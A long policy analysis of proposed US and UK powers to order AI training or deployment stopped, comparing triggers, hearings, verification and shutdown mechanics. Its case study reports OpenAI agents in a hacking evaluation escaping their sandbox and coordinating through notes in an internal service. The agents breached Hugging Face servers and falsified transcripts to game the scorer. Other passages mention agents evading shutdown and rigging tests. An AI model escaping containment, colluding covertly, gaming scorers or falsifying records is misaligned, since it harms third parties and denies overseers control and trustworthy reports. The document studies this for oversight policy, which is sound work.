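For a final order, the Secretary must set out the factual basis and the main reasons in writing. If the Secretary has published methods for judging the risk in question, the department must first prepare a technical assessment that applies them. Without published methods, no assessment is required. A Secretary who wants fewer constraints therefore has a reason not to publish any, even though published methods would help developers anticipate an order. A deadline for publishing them would solve this problem.

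A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. A model could stay off for years if the Secretary made about four findings a year. The expedited hearing applies only to provisional orders, so the developer has no right to a hearing before a renewal, but it can go to court or ask the Secretary to lift the order.

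The Secretary must lift all or part of an order once the developer meets the stated conditions or the activity no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply to have an order lifted at any time, even while a provisional order is in effect, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If the developer applied on 2 June, the answer would be due by 16 June, more than two weeks before the earliest hearing deadline in the table. But the developer has no right to see the evidence in this procedure, and the Secretary can summarily reject a repeat application that contains little new. A sensible developer would ask for a hearing at once and apply to lift the order only after fixing something.

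### Who learns of an order

The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders. Customers would notice within minutes if a provisional order shut down a popular product, but one against a training run or internal use could stay out of public view for more than six weeks.

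Congress would learn of an order sooner, because the Secretary must send a copy with the reasons to two Senate and two House committees within three days of each order or renewal. The Secretary must also tell them how an order ended within seven days of its end. Twice a year, the committees receive a report on all uses of the power, including the outcomes of hearings and lawsuits. They cannot veto an order, but they can question the Secretary in public.

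The June 2026 export control directive against Anthropic makes these requirements look more valuable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the national security concerns behind the directive as undefined. An order under section 8 would have had to describe the danger, any available fix and the conditions for restoring access.

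However, Section 8 might not have governed that case. It is the exclusive route only for restrictions based wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. An official who cites some other concern, or gives no clear reason, could still try to use export controls. The developer would then have to prove what the real reason was.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The order in the U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act is much simpler. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as a model sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut it down. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company gets no chance to fix the problem first.

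The department may learn of the incident late, because a company would have 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it. That is a long time if a model is out of control, though the department could act earlier on information from another source.

A company that receives an order must comply as soon as practicable. It must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), tell operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirm to the department that it has complied. Keeping the weights lets investigators reconstruct the incident and lets the company restart the model later, but the dangerous model still exists and needs protection from theft.

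If the Secretary issued an order at noon on 1 June 2027, the company could petition for reconsideration until noon on 3 June, but the petition would not pause the order. The Secretary would have five days to decide, so a petition filed at the deadline would need an answer by 8 June. If the Secretary did not respond, the bill would treat the petition as refused. The company would have until 31 July to challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

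The bill sets no dates after that. The order does not expire, and the Secretary need not state the conditions for a restart or renew the finding. The department could presumably lift its own order, but the bill would not require it to reconsider once the danger had passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a model goes back into use unless the government keeps justifying why it should stay out of use.

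A company could argue that an indefinite shutdown violates the bill's requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. But the bill doesn't make clear whether an order must stay proportionate or only be proportionate on the first day. Congress could settle this by borrowing the 90-day limit from the other bill. The bill also requires the department to report to Congress after each order but doesn't say when, so Congress could add a deadline.

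### Could a Kill Switch order halt training?

A common reading of the Kill Switch Act is that it could take a model out of use but not halt training. The actions it lists support this reading: stopping inference (running a model to produce outputs), ending user access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. The bill also calls its scale of milder measures a "deployment-corrections framework", which suggests its drafters had released models in mind.

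But the list is not exhaustive. The Secretary may order any step that is proportionate to the incident, and such an order "may include" the listed measures, wording that naturally introduces examples. If a model caused the incident during training, halting the training could well be proportionate. The milder measures the department must consider when it writes its rules also include reducing the computing power allocated to a system, and the bill does not limit this to computing power that serves customers.

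An order to stop inference, one of the listed steps, would also stop much of modern training, because reinforcement learning requires running the model. The developer has the model attempt tasks, scores the results and adjusts the weights accordingly. Such an order would not clearly stop pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text from a fixed collection.

A developer would argue that a judge should read the general words in light of the specific ones, all of which concern a system in operation. This argument is strong if the department tries to halt the pretraining of a new model because an older one caused an incident. The new model has caused no incident, and it may not be a covered system until its computing costs pass $100 million. The argument is much weaker if the department halts further training of the model that caused the incident. The common reading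 therefore goes too far, but a government wanting to stop a new training run would be unwise to rely on this bill.

The bill is also unclear about internal use. It covers companies that operate a qualifying system and make "such technology" available to others. A company that sells one model is probably covered for its unreleased models too, but it could argue that the phrase refers only to the model it sells. A developer that sells nothing would not be covered.

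If Congress passed both bills unchanged, they would conflict. Section 8's exclusivity does not apply to laws that expressly refer to that section, but the Kill Switch Act does not mention it. After an incident, a developer could therefore argue that Homeland Security's order was unenforceable because its real purpose was to prevent the next catastrophe. The department would answer that the order was based on an incident that had already happened. Adding a sentence to the Kill Switch Act that refers to section 8 would prevent the dispute.

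### California's earlier attempt

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before they started training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Their safety protocols would have had to describe when they would do so. The attorney general could have sued over violations, but the bill gave no agency the power to order a shutdown directly.

The bill defined a full shutdown to include halting the model's training as well as its operation, so it addressed training more clearly than the Kill Switch Act does. The shutdown duty covered modified versions of the model only if the developer controlled them, which mattered to companies that publish their weights. The bill also told developers to consider the risk that a sudden shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only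 the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

The Kill Switch Act would revive the duty to maintain a shutdown capability and add a federal power to order a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act includes a power to order a stop but no express duty to prepare for one.

### A standing limit on training and research

Under both federal bills, a developer may carry on until an official finds a reason to intervene. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants some limits to apply all the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader effort to pace the frontier. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

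In June, Amodei called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes his November proposal, which would also let the government block training, before a dangerous model exists. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

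Unlike a section 8 order, the waiting period would apply without a finding that a particular model was dangerous, so it would cover harmless models too. Even the 60-day version would outlast a provisional order. But the restriction would be much narrower, since it would apply only to the model's use in building its successor. The company could still sell the model or use it for other work.

The Secretary could impose the same restriction under section 8, which allows orders against particular uses, but only after judging a catastrophe to be imminent. That condition is poorly suited to recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models with little human guidance. Each step may look safe by itself, and an official may never be able to honestly call the danger imminent. This is the best argument for a standing rule, although such a rule also delays useful research when there is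 no danger.

Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on more capable ones. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

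A provisional order that halted training could last 45 days, and it would hold back one company while its rivals continued. Amodei calls six weeks, slightly less than that, "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which gives a rough idea of how far a mistaken order could set a developer back. A waiting period for every leading developer would do less to change their relative positions, although foreign developers outside the law's reach would gain on all of them.

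On the same day, OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of standing limit. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, developers would share limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing the next limit. Amodei's rule lets a developer proceed once it has waited long enough, but under this one a developer could be held back indefinitely if its safeguards were not good enough. Much more would therefore depend on who judges the proof.

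### Objections to the proposal

Less than two weeks before Amodei's essay appeared, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work in practice. Officials could at least check whether a company had waited a fixed number of days. They would still have to determine when training ended, which models count as new, and whether engineers were using a model for research or for ordinary programming. The last question is hard to answer from outside because models already produce most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Evaluators with the same access as employees could see much more of this, so they are close to essential for enforcing the wait.

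Evaluators would not be enough without penalties. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticised Amodei's September essay for comparing independent monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators, whose oversight works because the government can impose serious penalties. The November proposal partly answers this criticism. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as writing that the only way to ensure universal compliance is "to mandate it in law". But a legal duty to wait also needs a penalty large enough that a company in a close race would not simply pay it.

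David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large developers with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

One reply is that the rules need not apply to small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and pass a financial threshold. If Congress drew a similar line, most startups would avoid the costs Sacks describes. VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply, that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially those anyone can download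 and strip of safeguards.

These replies conflict. An exemption for small developers answers the charge of regulatory capture but does not cover the downloadable models, and covering those models would bring back the costs that Sacks objects to. For emergency orders and waiting periods, the exemption is the better choice because both tools are aimed at the few companies whose models advance the frontier. A waiting period triggered only by such models would also burden the leaders more than the companies catching up with them, which weakens the claim that the rule is meant to protect the leaders.

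Sacks's concern about custom models applies more strongly to section 8. Many businesses build their own versions of a large developer's model and run them on that developer's computers. An order against the original model would by default cover those versions too, even if nobody had found anything wrong with them. The Secretary could exempt them, and probably should when the danger comes from a feature they lack.

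Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any AI law would have to survive a veto by an administration that prefers light regulation. An emergency power that covers only imminent catastrophes and expires after 90 days probably has a better chance of surviving that veto than a permanent power to block training.

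## What must be shown before a stop order can issue

The FRONTIER Act allows an order on the ground of an "imminent" catastrophe, but defines the term so loosely that it could cover dangers years away. The AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only after an incident has happened, though the incident need not have hurt anyone.

### A present risk or an imminent harm

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before a stop order can be issued. The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties or very large property damage. The risk must be present or impending, but neither definition limits how far off the harm may be.

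Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but gathering the equipment would take two years. The Secretary could arguably issue a stop order on the day the model becomes available, because the risk is present from that day even though the harm is not imminent in the ordinary sense.

Under this wide reading, the Secretary could also act against recursive self-improvement without predicting when a catastrophe would come, which weakens the argument for a standing waiting period. But "imminent" would then exclude almost nothing. The bill requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, and a candid assessment might contain everything the Secretary needs for an order.

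Courts generally follow a statute's own definitions, and the Supreme Court has read "imminent" in a similar way. In Meghrig v. KFC Western (1996), a case about contaminated soil, it described an imminent endangerment as a threat that exists now, even if its effects come later.

Two other passages in the bill favour a narrower reading. Verifiers must alert the Secretary when a developer's safeguards are inadequate "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". Those words would be unnecessary if every existing catastrophic risk were imminent. The Secretary may also skip the usual notice to a developer when the "imminence" of the risk leaves no time for it, which treats imminence as how soon the harm could come. A court would probably accept that the harm can come later, but not that a dangerous ability is enough by itself. It might also ask for evidence that safeguards have failed,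 for example. Congress could settle the question by defining an imminent risk as one that could cause harm before the bill's slower remedies took effect.

The rest of the definition is narrower. The harm must come from a single incident, so a thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not count. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
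- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that mismanaged a power grid under human supervision could kill hundreds of people without doing any of these things. The definition closely follows the one in California's SB 53, where it determines which risks a company's safety framework must address. It is less suitable for an emergency power, because a government trying to prevent mass deaths has little reason to care what kind of conduct would cause them.

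### An incident that has already occurred

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act allows an order only once a covered incident "has occurred". One kind of covered incident is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

The other kinds require no harm. They include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The last kind is loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this would include a coding assistant that rigs a customer's tests so that its faulty program seems to work. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

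The bill addresses the risk of a future incident in one place. When the department writes its rules on shutdown capability, it must consider requiring measures that apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of a covered incident. But the provision that lets the department issue an order does not include this wording, so the department would have to wait for an incident even if a developer ignored clear warning signs.

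| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Risk is present or impending | Incident has occurred |
| Casualties | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | At least 10 people killed |
| Damage | More than $1 billion, to property only | At least $100 million, of any economic kind |
| Can an order issue without actual harm? | Yes, if the risk of it is material | Yes, after concealment, interference with shutdown or loss of control |
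| Behaviour during testing | Counts | Does not count |

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best test of both triggers is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a copy of a model that carries out a task with software tools. According to its technical report, OpenAI was measuring the agents' hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards and was running the agents in sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model drove most of the attack.

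The agents had started to get round their restrictions two months earlier, during training. In May, some left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and by 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

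A day later the agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They were looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and some joined despite recognising that the attack went beyond their assignment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. METR's totals are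 estimates, because its team had only six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI agents, which it called often unreliable, for much of the reading.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July, when the company did not know whose model was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it the next day. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it.

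### Would the testing exclusion have blocked an order?

Ted Lieu cited the attack when he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the bill's text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had disclosed anything. The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which might have protected OpenAI from an order.

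Without the exclusion, the department would have had a strong case for loss of control, because the agents pursued goals OpenAI had not intended and bypassed its network restrictions. It could also have argued concealment. METR found that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they obtained their answers. Whether a scorer counts as a monitoring mechanism is debatable.

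OpenAI would have replied that the attack took place during a structured test. The department could not have defeated this argument just by showing that the test was badly contained. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, so "other structured testing" presumably includes tests outside a controlled environment.

The department's best answer is that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test. The exclusion exists because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to learn from it, and punishing them for finding it would discourage them from looking. That reason doesn't apply when the agents attack a real company that never agreed to take part. A court would have to decide whether "outside of" testing refers to the task OpenAI gave the agents or to the systems they attacked. The second reading fits the purpose of the exclusion much better, but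 the first is at least as natural.

The department could have avoided the problem by relying on the events of May. They happened in training runs, which are not tests, and loss of control requires no damage. But an order must be proportionate to the incident, and notes in a software service would justify much less than an attack on another company. Congress could solve the problem more simply by specifying that conduct affecting computers outside the test does not count as testing.

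### Was the FRONTIER Act's harm threshold met?

The FRONTIER Act's trigger does not exclude testing, and the attack fits two of the three kinds of conduct it covers. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the harm was far below the threshold. Nobody died, Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and no reported loss comes near $1 billion.

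That would not have ruled out an order, because the Act applies to what the model might do next. The Secretary could have pointed out that the agents found previously unknown security flaws and gained control of systems at a company whose files many others download. If they had altered a popular model or software package, the damage could have spread widely. OpenAI's defence, that the agents were only trying to get better test scores, would have been weak because an agent that breaks into computers for a trivial reason can still do great damage.

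A provisional order was therefore probably defensible on 20 July, when OpenAI knew that its agents might be responsible and had not yet shut down the research model. After 25 July an order would have been much harder to justify, because the Secretary must find that a model's development, deployment or internal use presents the risk, and OpenAI had by then stopped using the model. The bill counts storing a model as a possible source of catastrophic risk but does not list storage among the activities that an order can restrict.

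### When a stop is worth its cost

Officials will rarely know whether a catastrophe is coming, so they have to compare the harm an order might prevent with the cost of the delay. Let p be the chance that the model causes the harm if nobody stops it, r the share of that harm the stop prevents, H the size of the harm and C the cost of the delay. A stop is worthwhile when

p × r × H > C

Dividing both sides by r × H shows that the chance of harm, p, must exceed C / (r × H) to justify the stop.

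Suppose a stop costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day, or $900 million over the 45 days of a provisional order. If the stop would prevent 80% of a $100 billion harm, its expected benefit exceeds its cost when p is above about 1.1%. If the harm would be only $1 billion, roughly the Act's minimum, the order would cost more than it saved even if the harm were certain, because it would prevent only $800 million of damage.

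The table gives the lowest chance of harm that would justify each of three orders, with r at 0.8. The last row is for a stop order that affects only a research model with few users.

| Order | Cost | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days at $20 million a day | $900 million | Never | 11% | 1.1% |
| 7 days at $20 million a day | $140 million | 18% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
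| 45 days at $1 million a day | $45 million | 5.6% | 0.56% | 0.06% |

A short or narrow order can therefore make sense on evidence too weak to justify a long shutdown of a popular product. These costs are invented for illustration, and real ones are hard to predict. For example, OpenAI's research model had only a few users, but the company also delayed its frontier training runs after the attack.

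Officials could easily overestimate r. If the developer restarts the same model unchanged after 45 days, the order has mostly postponed the harm. A stop order also prevents little harm if someone has already copied the weights or a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model.

The formula also leaves out anything that people do not measure in money. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so 50 deaths would count for less than the stop's $900 million cost, a conclusion many people would reject. Section 8 does not require the Secretary to weigh costs, although verifiers must weigh a model's benefits.

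Irreversibility is another omission. A developer can restart a model that the government stopped by mistake, but nobody can undo deaths or reliably recall a model that has copied itself to other computers. This favours stopping early, especially when a few days of investigation could resolve the doubt. But competition can favour waiting, because a careful developer may lose ground to a careless rival and not recover it when the order ends.

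### What officials would know in time

Officials need evidence to estimate p, and most of it would come from the developer. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even during an evaluation. If the 72 hours had started on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July. Under the Kill Switch Act's 15-day rule, it would have been due on 4 August, ten days after the company itself had stopped the research model.

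The 72-hour reporting period could arguably have started as early as 27 June, when the responders already knew that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. A report would then have reached the government by 30 June, 11 days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. But a reporting duty works only if someone inside the company recognises that an event must be reported. The bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI's staff did not treat the activity as an emergency. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

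Victims may notice an attack first, as Hugging Face did, but they may not know who is responsible. From 16 to 20 July the government could have known that AI agents had broken into the company, but not whose they were. That would not have been enough for an order, because the Secretary of Commerce must name a developer and a model in it. Homeland Security would have had an advantage, because the Kill Switch Act would let it subpoena documents and testimony, and it could have questioned the few companies capable of building such agents.

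Evaluations can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, though a high hacking score does not show whether agents will hack anything outside the test. Training records may be more informative. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack, it found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model. A verifier with access to those records could have looked for the same trend. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. That is too slow for an emergency, but the summaries could help officials decide what to investigate.

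Employees are another source. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident through a confidential channel. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. The bill contains no protection against retaliation, whereas SB 53 protects some employees in California. An engineer who disagreed with the decision of 27 June would have taken a considerable personal risk by reporting it.

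Independent investigation takes longer. METR's team first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July and published its findings on 26 August. If the Secretary had served a provisional order on 20 July, the report would have appeared on day 37 of 45. If OpenAI had asked for a hearing at once, the Secretary would have had to decide it before the report came out. Officials would have to issue the first order on partial evidence, whatever triggered it.

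### Lower and higher triggers

The speed of the attack is the best argument for a lower threshold. Agents that can take over several clusters in 13 hours may finish before anyone reports an incident, so a government that has to wait for an incident will often act too late. The Kill Switch Act partly avoids this problem because it does not require harm. But the department has nothing to act on if a model successfully conceals its intentions, and the bill gives it no power over a model that is merely likely to escape.

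A lower trigger also makes mistaken and politically motivated orders more likely. Foreign customers are already nervous about such orders. After the White House abruptly restricted new models, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to a Reuters report cited by Politico. Governments and companies abroad may prefer less capable models if they believe Washington could switch off an American one on thin evidence.

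If the threshold for a stop order is low, developers might also look less hard for problems. METR writes that while drafting its report, it was aware that its findings could discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in after an incident. A possible shutdown would deter them much more than an embarrassing report. This is a good reason to shield what happens inside a test from stop orders, even if that protection should end when the agents get out.

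Each bill sets the same trigger for every order, however severe. The FRONTIER Act requires imminent catastrophic risk for a ban on one risky use as well as for a complete shutdown. Under the Kill Switch Act, any covered incident could lead to a shutdown of unlimited length, subject only to a proportionality requirement. A better rule would let the government impose a short, narrow restriction once a model has escaped its developer's control, without having to forecast a catastrophe. Anything longer or broader would require evidence of very large harm. Such a rule would have let the government cut the research model off from outside networks at the end of June, when delaying an internal test by a few days would have done OpenAI little harm.

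## How a stop is carried out and checked

A stop order has no effect until engineers act on it, and the government then has to check whether they did. How hard each step is depends on whether the model is still in training or already public. Engineers can easily pause a training run, but outsiders can't easily see whether it has stopped. Anyone can tell when a public product has gone offline, but shutting it down may harm its users.

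### Pausing a training run

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights and everything else the program needs to continue. Engineers can pause a run by saving a checkpoint and ending the program, then resume it later by loading the checkpoint. They do this routinely because chips often fail in a run that uses thousands of them.

The main burdens on the developer are therefore idle chips and lost time. If 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a halt costs $4.8 million a day, or $216 million over the 45 days of a provisional order. A developer could avoid much of this cost by giving the chips other work, such as serving customers or training a model the order doesn't cover. That would make the stop cheaper but harder to check, because the data centre would stay busy.

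An unfinished model saved as a checkpoint is also a working model. Staff could still use it, or someone could steal it, so an order to halt training should also state who may use the checkpoint and how the developer must protect it.

### Cutting off users

A deployed model runs as copies on many servers. To stop it, the developer can refuse new requests, cancel customers' access keys and unload the copies. If cloud companies also sell access to the model from their own servers, the developer needs their help to stop those copies.

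A hospital that uses the model to summarise patient records, or a utility that uses it to sort alarms, would lose the service with little warning. An agent might stop halfway through a job, for instance after switching off an old database but before starting its replacement. Customers can keep a second model ready, though they would have to test it beforehand. Stopping a model doesn't stop ordinary programs it has installed on other computers. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, someone still has to find those programs and cancel any stolen passwords.

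A narrow restriction works only if the developer has already built the means to apply it. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models barred only foreign nationals, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It suspended access for everyone until the Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

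### Ending internal use

A ban on internal use may halt much of the developer's own research. It could also delay fixing a dangerous model, because the people investigating it usually need to run it. An order should normally allow them to do so on isolated machines.

This is also the hardest stop to check, because no customer would notice whether the model is off, and the chips that ran it may now be running another model for the same staff.

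| What stops | How engineers do it | Main cost | Best evidence that it has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Save a checkpoint and end the run | Idle chips, lost time | Power use, chip records, inspection |
| Deployment | Refuse requests and unload the model | Disruption to users | Test requests from outside, server logs |
| Internal use | Withdraw staff access and unload the model | Delayed research and repairs | Access logs, inspection, interviews with staff |

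### What the Kill Switch Act would make companies build

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act would make companies prepare for a stop order. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring companies to be able to carry out the actions an order may include, from suspending one account or pattern of use to a full shutdown.

The department would also have to consider requiring a series of milder steps. Suppose a model doing office work for customers starts probing outside networks. The company could first limit the model's speed, users or computing power to slow the damage while staff investigated. It could disable one capability, here the network connection, so that customers could still use the model to write and analyse text. It could move essential operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. If none of this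 worked, the company could suspend the model, and finally shut it down.

Reverting to an earlier version is probably the most useful step for a hospital or utility, provided the older model doesn't have the same fault. But the department would only have to consider these steps and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It could leave the steps out of its rules, and companies would then need little beyond the blunt tools and the ability to suspend accounts.

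The department's voluntary standards on how to shut a model down would be due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rules. Companies might therefore have to build the shutdown mechanism before seeing the government's advice on how it should work.

A more serious weakness is the bill's allowance for mistakes. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty report. But if a software bug made a shutdown mechanism fail in an emergency, the company could argue that it owed no penalty as long as it fixed the bug within that time. The bill doesn't expressly require drills, which would reveal such bugs earlier. Congress should require them and exclude emergency orders from the 30-day allowance.

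### Checking the developer's word

A company that received a Kill Switch order would have to confirm that it had complied, and the department would have to verify this by "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". Telemetry is the quickest of these and can show when the model answered its last request. The bill requires the company to preserve it along with the weights. But the company produces the telemetry, so a dishonest company could alter it or leave out some servers. Inspectors can compare the records with the machines, though they can't tell what a server is computing by looking at it.

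The word "or" would let the department rely on telemetry alone. The bill sets no deadline for the check and doesn't require a second one, so a company could pass and secretly restart the model a month later. Repeated, unannounced checks would be much harder to evade. If a company never sent its confirmation, the duty to verify wouldn't arise, but the department could still investigate and subpoena records.

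The FRONTIER Act has no matching verification duty. Commerce officials could order an extra assessment from a large developer's verifier, but smaller developers aren't required to have a verifier, so officials would have fewer ways to check their compliance with a stop order.

### Cloud companies, data centres and chip suppliers

Developers often train and run models on chips rented from cloud companies, so the government can also ask those companies to help carry out and check a stop. A cloud company can close the developer's account. Because it already measures usage for billing, it can also confirm that a job using 50,000 chips has ended, and it doesn't need to read any of the developer's data to do so.

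Whether the government could compel that help depends on the bill. A FRONTIER Act order would bind anyone who knows of it and helps the developer continue. A Kill Switch order would go to a company that operates a covered model, offers it to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model could meet that test. One that only rents out chips probably wouldn't, so the department would have to ask it to cooperate or go through the courts.

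The crudest way to stop AI computing is for the data-centre operator to disconnect the electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible in under a year, if the operator cuts both the main and the backup supply. Inspectors could confirm the shutdown from the site's power use, their knowledge of its generators, and perhaps thermal images. Disconnecting the electricity also stops everything else in the building, so the paper recommends keeping important non-AI computing elsewhere. Cutting the power would also erase records held only in the machines' working memory, so it is a poor first choice when investigators need telemetry.

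Chip suppliers have much less influence over a run already under way. They can withhold new chips and spare parts, but the installed chips generally keep working.

### Britain's data-centre amendment

British ministers have no general power to order any of this. On 2 June 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, told the House of Commons that there was "no big red button to shut down a data centre" that endangers the public (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

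Sobel proposed to create one by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored the amendment. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) gives its text. The amendment would have allowed regulations that let a minister shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. Such a risk could involve large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

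The wording was narrower than Sobel's description. Sobel told MPs that the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and cases where there was enough evidence that things would go wrong. But the text required an existing failure, caused by a system already available to essential services or to many people in Britain. A model still in training would not normally have met that condition. The minister could have closed a building where such a model was training only if another system, already released, had caused an emergency.

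The amendment's practical duties were better designed. Data-centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have had to explain the order to Parliament within seven days. If an operator refused an order, officials could have closed the premises or switched off the systems, and the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

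Sobel spoke in the Commons debate on the bill on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs voted on three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), but Sobel's was not among them. The bill passed without it. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

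The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it stayed available elsewhere or someone developed it there.

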